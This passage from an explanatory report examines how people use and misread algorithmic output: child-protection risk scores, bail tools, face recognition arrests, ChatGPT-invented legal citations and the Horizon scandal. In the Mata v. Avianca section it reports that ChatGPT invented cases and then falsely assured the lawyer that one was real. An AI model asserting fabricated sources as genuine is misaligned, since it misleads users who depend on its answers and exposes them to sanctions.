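The fall in injuries is the easiest result to understand, but it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, a *p*-value of 0.05. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. The harm index just passes the threshold, but Grimon and Mills had chosen only its six components before the trial, not how to combine them, and a simple count of relevant visits gives a weaker result (*p* = 0.100). They also had not planned the analysis of the worst 1 per cent. The score had no detectable effect on new reports or removals, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

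Two other findings make a real effect more likely. All six components moved in the right direction. Also, in 11 per cent of the cases assigned to receive a score, the team tried to look it up but the software failed to show it, and those children did no better than children in the group without scores.

### How children could benefit if teams did not follow the scores

The tool did not make teams investigate high-scoring children more often, which is the effect one would expect from a useful risk score. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of cases with or without the tool, and in both groups a child's score had almost no relationship with the chance of an investigation.

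A team can have good reasons not to follow the score. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and forbids one when the report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. The agency had also investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, and another visit might achieve little. The score measures only a child's risk, so the team has to judge how much a visit would reduce it.

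The score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Random assignment made the two groups of children similar at the start, so comparing the children whom teams did not investigate shows how well the teams judged risk. When teams had the score, these children later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower, which suggests that teams were better at recognising who was safe, though the result was only borderline significant. Investigators, who did not normally know the scores, also found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6 per cent without it.

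Grimon and Mills propose that the score shifted workers' attention to information not included in the score. A team that no longer has to piece together a long family history can think about what the caller has just reported and whether anything has changed. To test this, they analysed the notes teams wrote during discussions. With the score, mentions of siblings or custody became 4.1 percentage points more common (*p* = 0.059), and words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", became 4.3 points more common (*p* = 0.039). The benefits also came almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

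This explanation is plausible, but a slightly higher frequency of certain words is weak evidence for it. The length of discussions did not change significantly, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

For better choices to produce an effect this large, the children affected would have to benefit a great deal. Suppose the score led teams to investigate a different child in 5 of every 100 cases. To lower the average harm index of all 100 children by 0.05, each newly investigated child would have to improve by a full standard deviation, even if the children who were no longer investigated were no worse off. That is about twice the difference between children whom the county placed in foster care and those it did not. Such an effect is still possible because harm was concentrated in very few children.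 The worst-off 1 per cent were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average on the harm index, so a team that reached a few of them in time could lower the average considerably.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The law did not allow the county to leave the decision to the algorithm, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They took the children whose scores had been calculated but not given to the teams, ranked them by score, and assumed that the algorithm would have selected the top 30 per cent for investigation. This divides the children into four groups.

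| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the harm that occurred | Assume that harm would have been no worse without the investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred |

The assumption in the top right cell, that cancelling those investigations would have hurt nobody, favours the algorithm. Teams with the score still had slightly better results than the algorithm alone in this best case, unless an investigation lowers a child's harm index by more than a full standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm did better together than either would alone. The evidence is stronger for the improvement over people alone than for the improvement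 over the algorithm alone.

They also considered a rule that would force teams to investigate every child with a very high score. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was only about 0.1 (*p* = 0.070 for the difference). Teams that could see the score were apparently already finding most of the endangered children the rule would have caught.

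### Which results on equality are uncertain

Without the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children, and girls suffered more than boys. These gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller with the score, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with their statistical software.

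Grimon and Mills also calculated what someone should believe after the trial if they had initially thought that any change in the gaps, from a large reduction to an equally large increase, was equally likely. That person could mostly rule out the score having widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. The results for Black children are too uncertain to support that conclusion because only 170 took part.

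The small number also makes the most striking result on race less certain. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. With the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. Some groups in this comparison had just over 20 children. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by an estimated 13 percentage points with the tool, but this estimate is also imprecise.

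The estimates indicate that following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without it. A trial that compared only teams with and without the score would have missed this, because the teams did not follow the score.

### When the Allegheny tool showed the wrong score

A technical fault in Allegheny County gave researchers an unusual chance to see what workers do with wrong output. The software wrongly read parts of some families' records as zero, so hotline workers saw incorrect scores without knowing about the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016.

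Workers investigated almost 60 per cent of families when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, but about 30 per cent when a score in that range was correct or too high. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same score at the same rate, whether or not it was correct. Workers therefore avoided many of the omission errors that the fault could have caused.

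Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, and noticeably corrected for these only at the top of the scale. A removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker could skip only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all families flagged this way, and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

A worker who ignored the tool would produce the same pattern, because she would respond to the family's actual circumstances rather than the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether the tool had changed decisions. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the investigation rate rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent afterwards. This shows that workers as a group responded to the tool, but not that the same people followed correct scores and resisted wrong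 ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers could compensate because they heard the call and could still open the original records, which the fault had not affected. They also suggest that experience making these decisions before the tool existed helped. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this second idea in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using data on 76 workers. The fault lasted until February 2019, long enough for many new workers to join. After accounting for other case details, they found no evidence that workers with experience from before the tool compensated better than newer ones. Access to the call and the records therefore seems the more likely explanation.

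Both studies compare decisions with the score the model should have shown, which is itself only a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for independent evidence in what investigators did next. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This supports the workers' judgment, but it covers only the families they chose to investigate, and nobody knows how many of the rest needed help.

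### The selective labels problem

A decision often determines whether anyone can later find out if it was right, which researchers call the selective labels problem. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. The defendants she releases are also a poor guide to those she detains, because she may have detained them for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat described in a police report.

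It is hard to measure how often a judge or an algorithm is wrong about whom to detain. An error is visible when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone who would have committed none.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can reveal whether a score reduces the total number of errors, even though that total remains unknown. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases with a score and 1,000 without, and release 750 people in each group.

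| | Released and arrested again | Released and not arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| With the score | 190 | 560 |
| Without the score | 200 | 550 |

Random assignment means about the same number of people in each group would stay out of trouble if released. If that number is 700, judges with the score wrongly detained 140 (700 − 560) and judges without it 150. The totals are 330 errors with the score (190 + 140) and 350 without it. If the number is 750, the totals are 380 and 400. In both cases, judges with the score made 20 fewer errors.

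The method is less exact for an algorithm working alone. The algorithm would release some people whom the judges detained, and how those people would have behaved if released is unknown in both groups. Researchers can therefore calculate only the best and worst results consistent with the data.

Grimon and Mills reduced the problem differently, by using hospital records that exist for every child, whether or not the agency investigated.

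### A trial with one judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe this trial as the first real-world randomised test of a risk score in judges' decisions. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, the tool whose "high risk" flag for violence is easy to misread. Court staff gave the judge the tool's scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them only in cases with even numbers. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's work, family or record.

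The judge had to choose between release on a signed promise to return and cash bail, which a defendant must pay to go free. The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge chose a signed promise in about three quarters of cases, whether or not the score was provided. Agreement with the tool's recommendation rose from 70 per cent without the score to 75.5 per cent with it, so the judge took some notice of it.

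However, the tool did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate in relation to missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, including for many more people who would have caused no trouble if released without bail. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

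The trial evaluates only one judge, an important limitation that Grimon and Mills point out. Its 1,891 cases are enough to estimate fairly well how the score affected this judge, but not how it would affect one who is stricter, less experienced or more trusting. The same judge also decided the cases without scores, so if seeing scores taught the judge to look for the same risk factors in every case, the comparison would understate the benefit. The data are also preliminary, since the experiment assigned cases for 30 months and followed defendants for longer than these analyses cover.

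### Why better predictions have changed courts so little

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, and concludes that the scores have had modest effects at most. Its strongest evidence is the Dane County trial. It also describes an earlier review of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced scores. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, often because researchers only compared the periods before and after the change, when other things may have changed too.

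The potential gains look much larger. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. Crime could have fallen by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. To deal with selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues used the people whom lenient judges released as evidence about those whom strict judges jailed.

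Such simulations have another problem, which researchers call omitted payoffs. A judge may care about things the algorithm does not predict, such as a fair punishment or a defendant's job, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may reflect one of these concerns. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by studying bail decisions in which the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest.

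A simulation also assumes that someone acts on the algorithm's output, while real judges often override it. Overriding can be a good decision. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which the review also describes, some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. They were less likely to release people when the case file described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse also used contextual information, but they were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of how someone will behave before trial.

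Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign that judges over-rely on scores, and report that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time. This should reassure people who fear that judges will let a computer decide, but it is also a likely reason the effects are so small.

### Why field and laboratory results differ

Some of the apparent disagreement between the laboratory and field results comes from using different comparisons. In laboratory experiments, people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. In the Colorado trial, teams with a score did better than teams without one, and laboratory experiments also find that people do better with AI than without it. The Colorado trial therefore agrees with the laboratory average. The Wisconsin trial, in which the judge did not measurably improve, is harder to explain.

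Professionals did at least as well as the scores alone in both trials, probably because they had contextual information that the algorithms lacked. The Colorado algorithm had no access to the new report, and the Wisconsin one had no access to the details of the arrest. Participants in typical laboratory studies of risk scores see the same few facts as the algorithm, so they have little to add. But contextual information does not guarantee that a score will help, since the Wisconsin judge had plenty of it and the score still did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

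Team discussion is another possible reason. Colorado workers had to explain their views to about four colleagues and reach agreement, while the judge decided alone. Grimon and Mills found somewhat larger benefits in larger teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random. The timing of the score may also matter. The Douglas County teams looked at the score only after forming an opinion and rarely changed their minds, while the teams in this trial looked at it before deliberating.

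Knowing what goes into a score should help people avoid counting the same fact twice. At the end of the trial, supervisors in Colorado correctly recalled that the tool summarised a family's history and did not cover every future danger, which some workers in other counties missed. But the Wisconsin judge also received a printout of the relevant facts with every score. A more important difference may be how much work the score saved, though no study has tested this explanation. The Colorado tool condensed several hundred pieces of information, which no team could review in a few minutes, while the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal record.

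Experience is a less likely explanation. Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when to rely on a system, but child protection workers rarely find out what happened to the children they did not visit. In Colorado, the benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, which gives no sign that workers were learning to use the score better.

Whether a tool seems to work can also depend on how its effect is measured. If Grimon and Mills had counted how often teams investigated high-scoring children, they would have concluded that the score had no effect. Most laboratory tasks have a correct answer, but a decision about a child can be judged only by a later outcome, which depends partly on the decision.

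Finally, chance may explain some of the difference. The main Colorado result has a *p*-value of 0.046, and the Wisconsin trial observed one person. A separate randomised trial of a similar child protection tool could have provided a check, but according to Grimon and Mills, it was too small to detect effects on children, partly because the pandemic disrupted it.

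## What harm has followed from misunderstood output?

The best-documented harms are arrests after face recognition searches, court filings that cite cases a language model invented, and the prosecution of British sub-postmasters over shortfalls in their accounts. Horizon, the accounting system in the British case, was conventional software, not AI. Court records and public inquiries can show how one misread result puts an innocent person in jail, because lawyers and judges go through the documents and question the people who wrote them. Trials of a system can show whether it helps on average, but they rarely provide this kind of detail.

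### How a possible match became an arrest

Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. If the person is not in the database, every face the software returns belongs to someone else.

Robert Williams's lawsuit against the city of Detroit describes how a search for a matching face made him a suspect. In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop. The cameras filmed him from above, in poor light, with a cap hiding part of his face. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Williams, the Michigan State Police searched for a match to a still from the video and sent Detroit an "Investigative Lead Report" that named him. The report included a statement in capital letters that this was not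 a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

The report gave no similarity score and no other candidates, and Detroit police did not ask for them. The matching photo came from Williams's expired driving licence. The detective should have been more doubtful because the search had not returned the state's newer photo of Williams as a likely match.

A shop assistant had spoken to the thief for about 25 seconds, but no one from the shop took part in a line-up. The detective instead arranged for a security consultant to look at six photos. The consultant had seen the theft only on video, and another detective had told her that face recognition had already found a match. She chose Williams. The request for an arrest warrant stated that face recognition "came back with a hit" and did not mention that the consultant was not an eyewitness. Williams was driving home from work outside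 the city during the theft, but nobody checked where he had been.

Officers arrested him in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The complaint gives only his side, but it quotes Detroit's police chief at the time, who called the detective's work "clearly sloppy". The city later settled the lawsuit.

The warning on the report did not reach the magistrate who approved the warrant. In another case, the wording grew stronger as it was passed on. A letter from the ACLU (2026) quotes a bank investigator's memo about withdrawals by an impostor in Maryland. Face recognition software had "suggested" Kimberlee Williams, a woman in Oklahoma, and the investigator wrote that comparing photos then "resulted in the identification of Williams". *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) reports that the investigator told police in two other counties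 only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

### A "93% match" and a line-up

In Robert Dillon's case, the output that police misread also included a number. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that a sergeant ran poor-quality pictures of the man through FACES, a database that police across Florida use, and reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The investigating officer treated the match as close to certain.

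The score measures how similar the software finds two images, not the probability that they show the same person. FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one stranger's image in a million scored as high as Dillon's, a search would still return about 38 strangers' images.

The officer made some checks, but the warrant application left out the results that favoured Dillon. Licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of his vehicles around the date of the crime. This is weak evidence, because he could have travelled some other way. His address is stronger evidence, because the restaurant's manager described the suspect as a regular customer and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon had also told the officer about a distinctive scar on his face.

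The application did include the manager's choice of Dillon from six photos, which she made with "100%" certainty. But Dillon was in the line-up only because the software had found that he resembled the suspect, and the other five people were there because they resembled Dillon. Her choice was therefore not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60 per cent of the time, and picks an innocent suspect whom police found through a tip-off 10 per cent of the time. Her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike from a database of millions, she might pick him 50 per cent of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the odds of guilt start at 1 to 9, her choice raises the probability of guilt to 40 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. An officer who gives both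 choices the same weight is double counting, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did with the AI's readings.

### The known arrests

By November 2026, there were at least 16 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition searches. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April. The ACLU of Florida put the number at 15 in June, after news that a North Carolina man had spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes another, the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky for cheque fraud. He showed that he had not been at the bank, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

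The total depends on what counts as a documented case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a lower figure of at least nine in March 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on a man in Jacksonville who may be a seventeenth case, but his real name is not public, so he may already be on the other lists.

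In at least seven of the 14 cases on Yu and Wessler's list, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up that police had built around the software's result. Police also overlooked facts that a face search does not cover. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for the DNA and fingerprint results, which would have pointed to someone else.

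Officers often had instructions not to treat a match as proof. The police departments in Dillon's and Osorio's cases both had policies that called a match an investigative lead. In a lawsuit over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, the officer testified that the match had needed corroboration and had none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In November 2026, the judge in Osorio's case ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

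### Experiments on checking a match

A face recognition result can influence the person who is supposed to check it. *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) describes an experiment in which 376 volunteers rated the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a decision about whether the pair matched, supposedly from a computer or a person, and others saw only the faces.

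The earlier decision moved ratings by a full step on the scale, whether it came from a computer or a person. The volunteers told matching pairs from different ones just as well with it as without it, so they were still looking at the faces, but they changed how much resemblance they required to accept a match. An officer who requires less resemblance will accept more correct matches and more wrong ones.

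Checking a list of candidates is difficult even without this influence. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested people on lists that software had selected from a passport database. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists of adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Neither experiment studied police officers working on a real case, where they can look for evidence beyond the photos.

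### Why a lawyer believed in invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023, his lawyers answered with a brief that cited several earlier court decisions. The airline's lawyers could not find some of these decisions because ChatGPT had invented them, including the case names, courts and quotations.

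Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, told the court that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of super search engine and did not know it could make up cases. He had misunderstood what the system was for. A search engine can return an irrelevant case, but the case will normally exist. Schwartz assumed that ChatGPT's answers also came from real cases, when the text had no such source.

He tried to check one case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT answered that the case was real and that he could find it in the main legal databases. Like the line-ups in the arrest cases, this was not an independent check, because the answer came from the system he was checking. Looking the case up in one of those databases would have exposed the problem. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, had not read the cases either.

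When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they submitted text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He objected that the lawyers had not checked the cases and had kept defending them after the airline and the court questioned whether they existed. He found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

### Later filings and heavier sanctions

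Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By late 2025 it held more than 500 cases worldwide, many involving people without a lawyer, and courts have continued to find more.

Some later penalties are much larger than the one in *Mata*. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of false citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A Massachusetts judge barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar, which can discipline lawyers (Law360 Pulse, *Fla. Attorney Fined,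 Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

AI output can also include invented facts about a case. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that a filing to the state's high court contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT. A lawyer who looks up every citation could still miss this, because testimony is in the trial record, not in a legal database.

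After so much publicity, fewer lawyers can plausibly claim to have mistaken a chatbot for a search engine. Many probably know that a model can invent cases but expect the answer they received to be sound, or assume that a colleague has checked it. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct. One of them said he had received the brief at the last minute. Telling lawyers what a language model is would do little to prevent this kind of error.

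### How Horizon's shortfalls became thefts

In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a computer system from ICL (later part of Fujitsu), in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their sales and payments into it. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the screen showed a shortfall.

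A shortfall is only the difference between two figures. Money could be missing because of theft or an honest mistake, or Horizon's figure could be wrong. The Post Office generally assumed Horizon's figure was right and demanded the money from the sub-postmaster. In many cases, it also assumed the sub-postmaster had been dishonest.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double on her screen while she followed instructions from the Post Office's helpline. The shortfall eventually reached about £36,000. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of it. In 2008, she pleaded guilty to false accounting because she had signed off accounts that did not balance, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021.

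Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Sir Wyn Williams, who led the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

Checking a shortfall properly required the detailed transaction records and Fujitsu's list of known faults, which the Post Office often failed to obtain or to give to the defence. It instead pointed out that Horizon worked well overall, which is weak evidence about the cause of any one shortfall. Suppose 12,000 branches each close their accounts once a month, and the software creates a large false shortfall in only 1 of every 10,000 accounts. That is still about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 in 15 years. To judge what caused a particular shortfall, an investigator has to compare how often faults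 cause such shortfalls with how often theft does.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission advised that it was impractical and served little purpose. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise.

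Courts start from the ordinary assumption that computers work, so that nobody has to prove the reliability of every till and telephone system. But a defendant then has to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. That was hard for sub-postmasters, who could see only their own screens, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the fault records.

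In 2024, a special Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but left the presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. It suggested that a new rule exclude routine material such as text messages, digital photographs and breathalyser readings, because requiring proof of reliability for all of it could slow a large share of criminal trials.

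### Misreading, faulty systems and concealment

Misunderstood output was only part of what went wrong in these cases.

| | Face recognition arrests | Invented citations | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human misreading** | Police took a lead for an identification | Lawyers took generated text for real cases | Investigators took a shortfall for theft |
| **System error** | The software ranked an innocent person as similar to the suspect | The model invented cases | Faults created false shortfalls |
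| **Commercial pressure** | Little evidence in the complaints | Schwartz's firm had limited access to legal databases | The Post Office wanted to recover money and protect Horizon's reputation |
| **Concealment** | Warrant requests left out contrary evidence | Lawyers stood by the cases after others had questioned them | The Post Office withheld evidence of faults |

It is hardest to say what the software got wrong in the arrest cases, because a search that returns a lookalike has done what its developers intended, even though it has not found the culprit. Better algorithms would return fewer wrong candidates and may narrow racial differences. Most of the people in the known cases are Black, and many algorithms have produced more false matches for Black people. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms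 now show very small differences between groups, and that Dillon is white. But a more accurate algorithm will not help an innocent person if police still treat its candidate as the culprit.

The Post Office Horizon case is the weakest example of human-cognitive bias. Many sub-postmasters correctly suspected that the computer was wrong and said so. The Post Office told some of them that nobody else had the problem. Staff who believed Horizon's figures may have shown automation bias, but those who knew about its faults and kept quiet did not. The inquiry found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors, and training them to interpret a shortfall correctly would not have solved this.

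### How common these errors are

Nobody can work out an error rate from these cases. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, but no public record shows how many lead to an arrest or how many of those arrests are wrong. The known cases mostly involve people who could prove their innocence and found a lawyer or a journalist. According to the AI Incident Database, which draws on a Washington Post investigation, some defendants never learned that face recognition had contributed to their arrest. Counts of invented citations are also incomplete, because they include only those that a judge or an opponent noticed.

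Case reports also do not show whether decisions would have been better without the system. The answer is fairly clear for some individuals. Detroit police had done nothing about the watch theft for five months before the face recognition search, so they would probably never have suspected Williams without the search. But witnesses also misidentify people when police use no software, and some searches lead to the right person. To judge the overall effect, researchers would have to compare similar investigations with and without face recognition, and count unsolved crimes as well as wrongful arrests.

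Even a clear error may not change the result of a case. In *Mata*, the judge dismissed the claim because the passenger had sued too late. His lawyers would have avoided a fine if they had cited real cases, but he might still have lost.

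## Which designs reduce these errors?

Designers have tried explaining the output, making people think before they accept it, showing how reliable it is, simplifying it, and showing it less often. Employers have also tried training. Several of these measures have reduced over-reliance in experiments, but they did not necessarily improve decisions, because anything that makes people more sceptical will probably also make them reject some correct output.

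### How less over-reliance can mean worse decisions

Suppose the hotline tool recommends either investigating or closing each case, and is right in 80 of 100 cases. The county adds a pop-up that makes workers give a reason before they accept a recommendation.

| | Without the pop-up | With the pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that workers follow | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that workers follow | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
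| Over-reliance | 70% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 15% |
| Correct decisions | 82 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Accuracy drops even though over-reliance falls by 30 percentage points and under-reliance rises by only 10, because right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones. At these rates, the pop-up improves accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than a quarter of cases. The county might still want the pop-up if closing a dangerous case is much worse than visiting a safe family.

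A design that helps people tell right output from wrong avoids this trade-off. Explanations are supposed to do this, since a person who sees bad reasoning should reject the conclusion.

### Explanations that persuade

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one study of fake reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people were right 51 per cent of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they had learned nothing from the explanations.

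Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations for the reviews usually highlighted the words that supported the answer, while those for the law school questions were short written arguments.

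Showing people an explanation as well as the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of three tasks, which involved beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88. For beer reviews and law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy to see.

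The researchers also tried adding an argument for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases. But their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting an answer helps little if one cannot find a better one.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the expected benefit. If a right answer earns 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that catches and corrects every error is worth 10 cents on average, so it makes sense only for someone who would accept less than that for the effort. If a right answer earns 1 cent, the same check is worth a fifth of a cent. On this account, an explanation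 reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and highlighted a path to it as an explanation. The suggestion was right about 80 per cent of the time. Whenever it was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large mazes, which take a lot of effort to solve, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following it through the maze was hard work. Raising the payment for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In an extreme version of the highlighted path, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted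 a wrong answer.

This account can explain why Bansal and colleagues found so little benefit. Judging an argument about a law school question takes about as much effort as answering the question, while following a line through a large maze is much easier than finding the way out. It can also explain why bonuses did not help the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, since trying harder helps little when a person cannot tell when the AI is wrong.

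However, explanations work unusually well for mazes, because a wrong path always contains a visible error. A chatbot's argument for a wrong diagnosis may look sound at every step. For a lawyer, the closest equivalent is a link from each citation to the court decision, which would quickly expose an invented case. She would still have to read the decision to check whether it supports her argument.

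Evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with or without help from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis.

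GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, diagnosing 80 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 75 per cent when it gave a diagnosis alone. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after statistical adjustment for this difference, but the advantage was not significant among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Those were also the cases where the format could make the least difference.

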